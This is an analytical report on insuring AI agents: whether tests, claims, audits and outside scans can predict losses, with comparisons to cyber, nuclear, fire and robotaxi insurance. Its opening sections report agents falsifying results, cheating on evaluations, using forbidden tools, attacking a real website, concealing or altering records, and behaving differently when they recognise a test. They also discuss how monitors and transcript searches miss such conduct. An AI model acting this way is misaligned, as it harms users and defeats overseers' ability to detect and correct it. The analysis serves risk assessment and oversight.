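Earlier tests had shown that AI agents sometimes break rules to finish a task. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, published in 2025, reports that the model submitted falsified measurements and broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and, according to Højmark and colleagues, detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. The wallet incident involved a model from that family. An underwriter could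 have learned from these reports that such agents sometimes break rules, but not how often one would break into a government portal or what that would cost.

Most of OpenAI's incidents and Anthropic's four security incidents happened during training or evaluation, and nobody noticed the misbehavior at the time. The incidents therefore don't fit the pattern of an agent that passes its tests and then fails in use. In the hospital-bed case, an automated grader marked some of the agent's answers wrong and others right. Reading the existing records more carefully would probably have helped more with these failures than disguising the tests better.

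There is also little reason to assume the agents were following a strategy. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies mostly blamed operational mistakes and tasks that were too hard or impossible. In the wallet and hospital-bed cases, the agents wrote openly about whether their actions were ethical. The researcher Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Forlini, suspects that graders had rewarded undetected cheating in earlier training. That would be closer to the o3 experiment than to a hidden plan. However, OpenAI said in a report on its own network that some agents tried to conceal what they had done, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026).

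An agent that mistakes the real world for a test can cause as much damage as one that knows the difference. In Anthropic's security incidents, which were almost the reverse of the example with 99% recognition, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

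Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes milder cases. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic described the real-world effects as minimal. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic has since built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them before they run and alerts a person. This could reduce detection time from months to seconds for actions the classifier recognises.

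Outsiders found some of the evidence first. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes how independent researchers documented more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had made to the German wiki. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Fortune (2026) linked the agents to 12 more websites, partly by using a university's public traffic statistics. An insurer that relied only on a developer's disclosures during the summer would have had an incomplete record.

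### Would claims do better?

Claims have an advantage over tests when a strategic agent fails often. The agent that recognises 99% of tests and fails in 1% of real conversations would fail about 40,000 times a year if 40 lenders used it for a total of 4 million conversations. With one claim for every 5,000 failures, the insurer would receive about eight claims that year. An insurer that had priced from 5,000 clean tests would have expected one claim every six years, so it would discover its mistake within months of the first claims arriving.

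Suppose an agent misbehaves only when it can move a large sum without review, and that this opportunity arises once in 200,000 conversations. A single lender's agent would get such an opportunity about once in two years, so it would have a 61% chance of completing its first year without misbehaving. If people noticed only one such act in ten and traced it to the agent, the chance of a year without a claim would be 95%. Across 40 lenders, the agents would cause about 20 losses a year, and the insurer would receive about two claims.

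An agent that waits for a worthwhile opportunity to misbehave causes no claims until it gets one. Ten years of claims and logs from an agent that can pay out only EUR 100 at a time contain no evidence about how it would behave with access to EUR 1 million. A company that gives an agent more authority because of its clean record may be relying on years in which misbehaviour wasn't worth the risk of discovery.

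An agent can also remove the evidence needed to support a claim. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies of agents that altered records, hid changes to code or mislabelled transcripts. Anthropic found these cases by looking for them. If an agent altered the record of a payment, the customer might blame the bank or an employee, and the insurer might pay under a different policy or not at all.

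Users' reactions can reveal problems earlier than claims. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for unknown failures by having a reasoning model study how users respond to an agent's answers. OpenAI developed the method because some failures appear only in real use, however much testing comes first. Like claims, the method depends on users noticing that something is wrong, but they don't have to suffer a loss or hire a lawyer first.

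There is still little public evidence of such conduct. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR believes most of them happened in real use. The accounts often contain few details, so an insurer could use them to decide what to look for but not to estimate a claim rate.

### Where technical evidence can do more

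Reviewing a sample of real conversations combines the main advantages of tests and claims. If the agent fails in 1% of these conversations, a reviewer who reads 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, while 5,000 tests that the agent can recognise have a 39% chance. If the logs are complete, the reviewer doesn't have to wait for anyone to complain, although an agent that knows about the reviews might still adjust its behaviour.

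Before launch, a tester can come closest to this by giving the agent tasks from the company's real work, with its real tools connected to copies of the company's systems. This costs much less than disguising a test perfectly. If the agent recognizes 90% of tests instead of 99%, the failures it hides when it recognizes a test show up ten times as often, so the tester needs a tenth as many tests to find the same number.

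Searching an agent's transcripts can find conduct that nobody complained about, but only in the transcripts the search covers. Anthropic's first search missed the January case because it overlooked a whole set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Its second search began with automated checks on all 481 million transcripts, which flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. An underwriter who hears that a search found nothing should ask which records it covered.

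Access to a model's internals can reveal that an agent is aware of being tested even if it never says so, as it did with Claude Opus 4.8. It can't yet reliably show what the agent would do with that awareness. In the sandbagging audit, internal probes correctly flagged one model but raised false alarms about others. An insurer could therefore treat a warning as a reason to investigate, but not as proof.

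A safe agent and one that misbehaves only when it gets an opportunity that no test has reproduced and no customer has yet given it will both have clean tests, clean logs and no claims, if auditors can't read any difference in their internal activity. Because this evidence is equally likely from either agent, Bayes's theorem leaves the underwriter's initial estimate unchanged. If the underwriter started with a 1% chance that the agent is the second kind, the estimate is still 1% after a million clean tests and ten years without a claim. If the opportunity has a one-in-ten chance of arising each year, and the loss would be $10 million, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. That is more than the lender's entire $9,000 premium, and the calculation depends on the 1% estimate, which the underwriter had to guess.

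## Has technical evidence predicted losses in other kinds of insurance?

Insurers in other fields have also priced risks using inspections, tests and expert judgement, and later losses show how accurate some of those prices were. Cyber insurance is the closest comparison because computer networks, like AI agents, vary from company to company, change often and depend on a few large suppliers, and companies tend not to disclose failures in either.

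### The sceptics' case

In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped insurers would learn from claims which defences worked, then offer discounts to companies that adopted them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) write in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* that this didn't happen. They say most cyber insurers base premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security pays about the same as before.

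For years, American companies rarely had to report cyberattacks other than thefts of personal data, so insurers didn't know how often attacks happened or what they cost. Attackers also changed their methods in response to new defences, which made old data less useful. Insurers did not foresee a sharp rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums in response.

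Insurers also struggled to judge individual companies. Most relied on questionnaires, and even an honest answer can mislead. A company may say it uses multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, but have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) gives the example of a question about annual IT security spending, which many companies can't answer accurately because security is part of a larger budget.

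In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff write that brokers and customers press insurers to keep assessments light, so an insurer that insists on detailed testing may lose business to competitors. Insurers also learn less from claims than they could, because the lawyers they supply after an attack sometimes keep findings about missing safeguards out of the record, in case plaintiffs obtain them.

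Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to have the same problems, often more severely. Few insurers employ people who can audit an AI system, and experts don't agree on which safeguards work best. Schwarcz and Wolff make exceptions for car crashes, which are hard to hide, and for narrow performance guarantees. They also accept that pricing on revenue and industry may keep insurers solvent, but they object mainly that it gives AI companies little financial reason to become safer.

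### Trout's reply

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers have tools besides the premium. They can refuse to cover a company that doesn't use multi-factor authentication or, for AI, one that lacks certain defences against hidden instructions. Even crude premiums rise with the scale of a company's operations, which discourages it from taking on too much risk.

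In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout, who joined AIUC after this research, writes that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on annual questionnaires. AI should also be easier to study than nuclear power was at first, because testers can attack a live AI system cheaply.

Trout's main evidence on pricing is the industry's loss ratio, which is claims as a share of premiums. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, American cyber insurers had a loss ratio of 32.4%, lower than in earlier years. Loss ratios rose steeply in 2020 and 2021, but Trout attributes this to the sudden move to remote work during the pandemic, which created weaknesses that almost nobody had foreseen.

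Both points are weaker than they look. NotPetya caused about $3 billion in insured losses, but much of that fell on property insurers, including a $1.4 billion claim by the drugmaker Merck, so those losses never entered the cyber loss ratio. The pandemic can't explain how the ransomware surge began, because attacks were already becoming more frequent and severe in 2019.

A healthy loss ratio also doesn't show that insurers can tell good risks from bad ones, as Trout acknowledges. An insurer could charge every hospital of the same size the same price and still make a profit, especially if its policies exclude the largest losses. Schwarcz and Wolff concede that crude pricing may keep insurers solvent. The industry's overall results are therefore of little use in judging whether technical evidence predicts losses.

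### Do the best cyber insurers choose better risks?

Trout and colleagues use differences between insurers to argue that careful underwriting reduces losses. They sorted the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups by loss ratio. The lowest quartile averaged 29% and was consistently more than 20% below the market. During the ransomware surge, the gap between the lowest and highest quartiles grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020.

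But sorting insurers by loss ratio guarantees a gap between the best and worst. Suppose 20 equally skilled insurers had loss ratios that varied only by luck, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 22 points. The luckiest five would average about 27 points below the market, and the gap between the best and worst five would be about 53 points, the same as in 2019. If a bad year raised the standard deviation to 30 points, the gap would grow to about 73 points.

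Skill may still explain part of the difference. A fairer test would group insurers by how they underwrite or by their previous year's results, then compare their losses. Trout and colleagues point out that Beazley and Corvus, two specialists that combine insurance with security services, report similarly low ratios. That is useful support, but two successful firms are a small and selective sample.

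High prices can also cause a low loss ratio. Trout treats a ratio below 40% as a possible sign of overpricing, and the best quarter's 29% is well below that.

Trout and colleagues also cite a survey of German businesses, in which the cyber losses of insured companies rose by about 70% over four years while losses across the economy rose by 250%. Insurers may have selected safer companies or helped them improve their security, but companies that buy insurance may have been improving it anyway.

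### Matching security measures to incidents

Comparing individual companies gives better evidence, but a simple comparison can mislead. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, used a compulsory government survey of Israeli businesses. Companies with more security measures reported more incidents, so an underwriter who priced from the raw data would have charged them more. The pattern arose partly because many of these companies had bought the measures after an attack.

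To separate cause from effect, the researchers used a 2017 government security directive. They studied 993 companies that knew about it, 384 of which said they had implemented it in full. Those 384 had probably strengthened their security before the period covered by the survey, so the researchers used the difference between them and the rest to estimate the effect of security measures. The riskiest companies were large and used cloud services and e-commerce. For them, adopting six basic measures, including strong passwords, up-to-date software and two-factor authentication, reduced the estimated chance of an incident in a year from 80% to 42%.

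The underlying differences were much smaller. Companies that had fully implemented the directive averaged 15.8 out of 20 security measures, and 42% reported an incident. The others averaged 14.7 measures, and 49% reported one. The method also assumes that the directive reduced incidents only through the measures the survey counted, but a company that follows a 140-page directive is probably careful in other ways too.

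An insurer could not convert these results into a price. The survey counted attempted attacks as incidents, and only about 10% of the companies that had an incident reported any harm.

Data from Marsh McLennan, a large insurance broker, are closer to what an insurer needs. For *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), the company matched customers' answers to security questionnaires with a year of American claims and incident notices. It then calculated how much more likely a claim or notice was at companies without a given security measure. The last two columns of the table convert some of these ratios into prices, assuming that an insurer charges in proportion to this risk and ignores every other difference between companies.

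| Security measure | Companies that had it | Likelihood of a claim or notice without it, relative to with it | Price with it | Price without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings | 96% | 5.58 times | 15% below average | 4.7 times average |
| Central control of administrator rights on individual computers | 35% | 2.92 times | 56% below average | 1.3 times average |
| Advanced security software on devices | 82% | 2.23 times | 18% below average | 1.8 times average |
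| Repair of serious software flaws within seven days | 24% | 2.19 times | 47% below average | 1.15 times average |
| Yearly tests with fake phishing emails | 89% | 1.76 times | 8% below average | 1.6 times average |

The measure with the highest ratio would justify only a 15% discount, because almost every company already had it. Fast repairs would justify a much larger discount despite a lower ratio. The same could happen with certificates for AI agents if nearly every applicant has one, since an underwriter would then learn little from seeing a certificate, though a lot from finding it missing.

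The highest ratio is also the least certain, because it depends on the 4% of companies without the software, which would be only 40 in a sample of 1,000. Marsh McLennan examined each measure on its own and warns against multiplying the ratios, since a company that has one measure often has several others.

The results for MFA support the sceptics. Most insurers had named it among their top three requirements, but companies that did not use it broadly were only 1.44 times as likely to have a claim or notice as those that did. Requiring it only for administrators showed no benefit. Trout cites MFA as proof that insurers can find lasting safeguards. MFA may still be one, since a Microsoft study found that it reduced the risk to individual accounts by 99%, but a company that answers "yes" on a questionnaire may not have protected all of its accounts.

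In 2025, the broker reported in *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* that companies that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. Rehearsals mainly prepare staff for what happens after a breach, so they may be a sign of a well-run company rather than a cause of fewer breaches. An insurer can still use them to set prices, but requiring them of every customer might not reduce claims and would make them a less informative sign. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that companies now differ more in the quality of their security measures than in whether they have them.

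### What outside scans add

An insurer can use automated scans to examine the parts of a company's network that face the internet, such as web and mail servers, without relying on the company's answers or help. Bitsight, which sells these scans, describes a study by Marsh McLennan in *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics*. Marsh McLennan compared thousands of organisations that had incidents with others that did not, and found that 14 of Bitsight's measures were linked to incidents.

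*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviews 18 studies of security measures and real outcomes, 11 of them from industry. Its authors have ties to Coalition, a cyber insurer whose data are among those reviewed. How quickly companies repair known flaws was consistently among the best predictors of outcomes. At Coalition, policyholders with one unrepaired critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim, and those using software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely.

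The size of a company's operations was often a better predictor than its security. In one study in the review, revenue was the best predictor of claims. In another, the number of internet addresses and domains that web-hosting companies managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. Insurers that price on revenue are using one of the best predictors, even if this doesn't reward better security. For AI agents, volume of use may be equally important.

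The cyber studies show that technical evidence can separate better risks from worse ones, so the sceptics are too pessimistic. But insurers needed claims to find out which evidence mattered. Marsh McLennan described its 2023 analysis as an industry first, about 25 years after insurers began selling cyber cover. The most predictive measure was one that most insurers had not emphasised. An AI insurer can test agents from its first day in business, but it can't know which test scores predict claims until it has some claims.

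AI insurers will also find it harder to gather evidence from outside a company. Anyone can send questions to a public chatbot, but an insurer can't test an agent that processes invoices inside a company unless the company grants access.

### Nuclear plants

American insurers began covering commercial nuclear plants in the 1950s with almost no accidents to learn from. They formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, whose engineers inspect each plant. The pool can add a surcharge based on what they find. Trout and colleagues report that engineering reports have changed nuclear premiums by up to about 40%.

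The overall level of those premiums seems to have been reasonable. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers assumed about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years. A 1975 government report had estimated one per 20,000. According to Trout, a 1992 analysis of actual events showed that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

This is the best example of insurers pricing a rare disaster without much data, but it may make them look more accurate than they were. A premium pays for capital and uncertainty as well as expected losses, so insurers could have charged as if accidents were common while believing they were rare. The 1981 study also appeared two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and the premiums it examined may already have reflected that accident, although Trout says the insurers were accurate in the 1970s.

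If the government's figure had been right, the chance of any serious accident in 400 reactor-years would have been 2%, so the one accident that happened casts doubt on that figure. It doesn't confirm a higher estimate, because one accident in that time is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 72 to one in 16,000 reactor-years.

Prices for individual plants are even harder to check, because there have been too few accidents to tell whether plants with higher surcharges have more of them. The surcharges do correlate with regulators' reports and with a confidential safety index kept by the nuclear industry, but that only shows that different inspectors tend to agree. Insurers have gradually kept more of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers, which suggests growing confidence. But after inflation, the pool's maximum cover is not much higher than in 1957.

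### New rockets

A new rocket has no loss history, so space insurers study its design, the tests of its parts and its maker's earlier rockets. This evidence can mislead when something has changed. The first Ariane 5 broke up less than a minute after launch in 1996 because it reused Ariane 4 guidance software that could not handle the new rocket's higher horizontal speed. Its scientific satellites were uninsured, but insurers covered the communications satellites lost on the first two flights of Boeing's Delta III, in 1998 and 1999.

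Two losses don't prove that the premiums were too low. If an insurer assumed a 20% chance of failure on each flight, it would expect two failures in a row 4% of the time. It would need results from about 140 first flights to reliably distinguish a 20% failure rate from a 30% one, and many new rockets carry no insured satellite on their first flight. As with nuclear plants, an underwriter may have good technical reasons for a price but never learn whether it was right.

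The Ariane failure is a more relevant warning for AI agents than the statistics are. The software had worked well on the earlier rocket, but nobody had tested it with the new rocket's flight path. A company takes a similar risk when it moves a proven agent to a new task with new permissions.

### Fire protection

Fire insurers have many more losses to learn from. Since the early 20th century, they have used schedules to grade how well American towns can fight fires. The current schedule awards up to 105.5 points for emergency communications, the fire department's equipment and training, and the water supply. Property owners in towns with better scores pay lower premiums. A second schedule uses more than 1,200 pieces of data to grade how well a community adopts and enforces building codes.

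Trout and colleagues say that insurers give these discounts because the schedules work, and they cite research that found $11 in benefits for every $1 spent on up-to-date building codes. That research is good evidence for the codes, but it doesn't show how accurately a town's score predicts its losses. Insurers can check the scores' accuracy because they pay fire claims every year in towns with every kind of score. If two towns with the same score keep having different losses, an insurer can look for what the schedule missed.

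Even in this field, losses can fall by less than engineers forecast. American safety engineers estimated that a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking could prevent at least half of electrical fires. The national electrical code began to require it in 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell by about 27%, from 63,000 in 1996 to 46,000 in 2019. The estimate may still be right, since many older homes lack the device, but an insurer that had halved its expected losses from these fires in 1999 would have charged too little.

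Trout and colleagues propose a similar score for AI agents, based on their safeguards, monitoring, test results and management. Experts could choose the initial weights, but insurers would need claims data to correct them.

### What anaesthetists learned from claims

In anaesthesia, the technical knowledge came from claims. American malpractice premiums rose steeply in the 1970s, and insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists responded with the Closed Claims Project. The project collects confidential files on finished claims to study what went wrong. The society turned the findings into recommended practices, and insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who followed them.

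According to Trout and colleagues, deaths fell from one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. The share of claims that involved death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. Better drugs, equipment and training would probably have saved many of these patients anyway, but Trout and colleagues report that experts widely regard the project and similar work by insurers as a major cause of the improvement.

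The project could learn a lot from fairly few claims because its reviewers looked for causes. Claims alone can't show how often anaesthesia goes wrong, but doctors can learn what to change from a few dozen files with the same mistake. AI insurers could look for causes in their first claims too, as long as the policyholder kept the agent's traces, which record more of the agent's actions than a medical chart records of a doctor's.

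### Waymo's insurance claims

Claims data can become useful quickly when an AI system does one kind of work on a large scale, as with robotaxis. In a 2024 study, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims from 25.3 million driverless miles with more than 500,000 claims from 200 billion miles driven by humans.

| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
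|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% fewer |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% fewer |

With only two injury claims, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 99%. Both claims were also still open. But even a 72% reduction would justify a large discount, and an insurer could have offered it without understanding Waymo's software.

At the same claim rates, Waymo would have about 21 injury claims over the 271 million miles it had driven by September 2026, compared with about 280 for human drivers over the same distance. An insurer could then estimate the reduction in injury claims to within a few percentage points.

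Several features of robotaxis make this possible. Waymo operates the whole fleet, knows how far it has driven and uses the same driving system throughout. People hit by a car usually know that they were harmed and whom to blame. Insurers also have detailed records of human drivers for comparison. But AI agents in business do thousands of jobs for different companies, and for most of those jobs nobody has counted how often a human worker's mistakes lead to claims.

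### What AI agents have in common with the successful cases

Fire and nuclear insurers inspect things that change slowly. A fire hydrant that has enough pressure in March will probably have enough in June, and it works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. An insurer can't assume either about an AI agent, which may change after it is tested or behave differently during the test. The exception is where ordinary software limits what the agent can do, for example by capping its spending or blocking it from deleting files. An insurer could grade such limits much as fire insurers grade a town's water supply.

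Claims are easier to learn from when the technology is stable, but stability isn't essential. Waymo updates its software often, yet its claims are still informative because the task and the ways of causing harm stay much the same. An insurer could combine claims from business agents whose work is similarly fixed, such as handling refunds for many shops, even as the underlying models change.

Agents could also give insurers faster feedback than older technologies did. Trout and colleagues estimate that a cycle of developing an agent, deploying it and learning from its use takes about eight months, compared with ten years for cars and 50 for nuclear plants. Insurers benefit from this only if they find out about losses just as quickly. If a lawsuit took two years to settle, insurers would not know the cost of the mistake until three cycles later, so they would have to learn from incident reports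 and traces in the meantime.

They would also have to share what they learned, as the anaesthetists' insurers did. American law already allows insurers to pool claims data, but Trout and colleagues say that many prefer to keep it private for competitive advantage. The major cyber insurers formed a data-sharing company, CyberAcuView, only in 2021, after the ransomware surge had begun.

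## Does it matter who pays for the audit?

The engineers who inspect American nuclear plants work for the insurance pool that pays if a plant fails. A company that wants insurance for an AI agent usually brings evidence from an audit it paid for. The company wants to pass, and the auditor has a reason to be lenient because it wants to be hired again next year.

### Who gets paid, and who pays the claims

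AIUC is the clearest case because it writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The agent's developer pays AIUC a yearly certification fee. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, agreed on The Cognitive Revolution that fees run from five figures to six. The developer also chooses an accredited auditor to review its records. If the developer buys insurance, it pays the premium to an insurer, which pays AIUC a commission and may pass some of the risk to a reinsurer.

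| Party | Who pays it | What it gains from a pass | What it loses if a certified agent fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its customers | Sales to cautious companies, access to cover | The deductible, any loss above the limit, some customers |
| Auditor | The developer | A better chance of repeat business | Reputation, possibly its accreditation |
| AIUC, as standard-setter and tester | The developer | A better chance of a renewal fee | Reputation |
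| AIUC, as MGA | The insurer | Commission | Future commission, possibly its insurers |
| Insurer | The policyholder | The premium | The claim, up to the policy limit |
| Reinsurer | The insurer | A share of the premium | A share of the claim |

The insurer and reinsurer bear most of the cost of a failure, but neither of them runs the test.

### The comparison with credit ratings

*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* cites security researcher Zack Korman's argument that AIUC's combined roles create conflicts of interest at every step. A stricter standard reduces the number of companies that can qualify. A failed test delays both a paying customer's sales and AIUC's sale of insurance to that customer. An auditor that asks for more evidence may lose the next contract to a quicker one. Lenny Zeltser, who wrote the article, says that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already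 threatened the credibility of SOC 2, an older kind of security report.

Zeltser's closest precedent is credit ratings. Companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them, and this contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of the problem. One compared ratings of the same companies by an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency, and found that they differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. The other found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt products more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did.

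When The Cognitive Revolution's host raised the comparison, Kvist replied that Moody's had only its reputation to lose, while AIUC would have "skin in the game" through its insurance. His co-founder Rajiv Dattani said that AIUC would become an MGA and that insurers would pay it according to their profit on the policies, so it would earn much less or nothing after large losses. Kvist added that insurers would then refuse to work with AIUC and it would go out of business.

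### How much would AIUC lose?

The founders are right that this gives AIUC a financial reason for caution that the rating agencies lacked. But AIUC would lose only income, because the capital losses would fall on its insurers. Dattani said AIUC preferred not to carry the risk on its own balance sheet because established insurers can spread it across many kinds of business. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), published by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, names Beazley as one of AIUC's insurers.

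Why You Should Join, a newsletter that recommends start-ups to job seekers, describes AIUC's pay differently from Dattani. It says AIUC earns commission on premiums, and possibly extra commission if the policies meet targets for losses and sales volume. Ordinary commission typically provides most of an MGA's revenue, and the MGA earns it even on a policy that later produces a large claim. A volume target also rewards AIUC for certifying and insuring more agents.

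Neither the founders nor these two articles give a percentage for any part of AIUC's pay. Armilla also issues policies on behalf of other insurers, so a buyer or reinsurer has the same reason to ask how much of Armilla's pay depends on claims.

An example with invented figures shows why the percentages matter. A developer pays AIUC $50,000 a year for certification, and AIUC earns another $10,000 in commission on the developer's policy. A test reveals a weakness that adds a 2% annual chance of a $5 million claim, or $100,000 a year in expected loss. If AIUC fails the agent and the developer leaves, AIUC loses $60,000 a year. If AIUC passes it and receives 20% of the insurer's profit, its share of the extra expected loss is at most $20,000. Passing the agent would be more profitable than failing it unless AIUC bore at least 60% of that loss. In a year when other claims had eliminated the insurer's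 profit, the extra loss would cost AIUC nothing.

The threat of losing its insurers is stronger, since it puts the whole business at risk, but it works only if the insurers notice careless certification. In the earlier example of an MGA with 50 policies, they might not notice even after three years of claims. If carelessness doubled the annual chance of a claim on each policy from 2% to 4%, the MGA would expect six claims over the three years instead of three, but there would still be a 15% chance of three or fewer. A careful MGA would have an 8% chance of six or more. One notorious failure could hurt AIUC much sooner, so AIUC has more reason to prevent spectacular losses than a gradual rise in ordinary ones.

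Kvist's favourite precedent, Underwriters Laboratories, supports a different arrangement. Insurers, who paid the claims for fires, founded and funded it to test electrical products. The blueprint by Trout and colleagues also separates the roles, assigning standards and the accreditation of auditors to advisory bodies and asking insurers and MGAs to use the resulting audits. AIUC, where the blueprint's lead author works, performs both roles.

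### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on whether payment changes an audit comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions on three visits a year and reports to the regulator. The regulator could ban auditors for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost around 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

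Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, in 2009 and 2010. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
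- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at plants that had kept the old system.

| Result | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Soot and dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
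| Soot and dust readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at plants in the reformed system than at plants in the old one, so the reform did more than attract honest auditors.

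Plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

The experiment tested the reform as a package, so it can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks. Duflo and colleagues argue that each depends on the others. An auditor whose work wasn't checked could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. If auditors weren't randomly assigned, plants would keep hiring lenient ones. Random assignment alone would not help if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work. The accuracy bonus may have had its own effect, because reported pollution jumped at the reformed plants when the bonus began, but the researchers did not randomise it.

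### Would the reform work for AI audits?

AI developers choose and pay their auditors, much as the plants did. Duflo and colleagues believe this conflict of interest exists in every market for outside audits, but they caution that their results may not apply to other sectors and that back-checkers might start to collude with auditors over a longer period.

An insurer loses money when an agent wrongly passes an audit, so it has more reason to check than Gujarat's regulator, which lost no money when an auditor lied. But a misleading AI audit may be harder to detect. Auditors in Gujarat seem to have made up numbers, which a second measurement could expose. Invented results are a less likely problem in an AI audit than a developer choosing an easy agent to certify or tests leaving out difficult work. Repeating the same tests would only confirm the result. A useful back-check would need to test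 the same version of the agent on new cases drawn from its real work.

Random assignments would also need to be longer for complicated agents, because auditors would first have to learn the client's business. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than a year in such cases.

The cost of a second test looks manageable for larger policies. An insurer with 100 certified policyholders could choose 20 at random each year and pay a second tester to examine their agents. At an assumed $15,000 each, this would cost $300,000, or $3,000 per policy. That is a third of the hypothetical lender's $9,000 premium, but small compared with a six-figure certification fee. Policyholders who weren't chosen would also have a reason to be careful, since they could be chosen the next year.

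### Preparing for a known test

Even an honest tester can get a misleading result if the developer has prepared for the test. According to Why You Should Join, AIUC retests the cases an agent has failed until it passes them. The repairs should make the agent safer, but the measured failure rate may improve much more than the true one.

If an agent fails 2% of the time, a test of 5,000 cases will produce about 100 failures. If the developer fixes only those 100 cases, for example by blocking particular phrases, a retest on the same cases finds no failures, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.06% on the failure rate. On new cases, the agent still fails about 2% of the time, which is 33 times the bound. Even if the repairs removed half of the underlying faults, the true rate would be about 17 times the bound. An underwriter should therefore ask for the first-round results and for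 a final test on cases the developer has never seen.

Fixed sets of attacks have the same weakness. The Cognitive Revolution's host described *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by Nicholas Carlini and others, which found that developers can tune a defence to stop known attacks but human red teamers still get past it. Kvist answered that AIUC adds new incidents and research to its tests every quarter. He said there is no neat rule for when to stop testing, and that in practice it depends on how much assurance people want and will pay for.

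Mindgard advises companies to test their agents continuously so that they "fail privately" before the quarterly exam. This is good advice if the private tests cover different cases from the official ones, since tests that imitate the official ones may mostly improve the score. Mindgard also notes that AIUC has not published a procedure for what happens after a failed exam, so an insurer should find out whether it would be told about a failure.

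Developers can influence the standard too. Dattani said companies AIUC certifies suggest safeguards that have worked well for them. ElevenLabs, the first company to earn the certificate, gave technical advice on the standard, according to Mindgard. These companies know a lot about agents, but they have a reason to recommend measures they already use. AIUC also takes advice from security and risk managers at large companies that buy agents, including JPMorgan Chase, who have more reason to want a demanding test.

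### When insurers compete for the same customer

An insurer could respond to a weak audit by raising the price or demanding better tests, but the customer may then go to a competitor. Trout describes a market crowded with start-ups. Schwarcz and Wolff reported that brokers and customers in cyber insurance already press insurers to keep assessments light.

Competition can push prices too low even if every insurer does its best. Suppose a policy's true expected loss is $10,000, and each insurer's estimate is right on average but has a standard error of $3,000. If the estimates follow a bell curve and the customer takes the lowest, the winning estimate averages about $6,900 with four insurers and about $5,700 with eight. Economists call this the winner's curse. It is worse when evidence is poor, because the estimates vary more. A careful insurer can add a margin for this, but will then lose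 more customers to insurers that don't.

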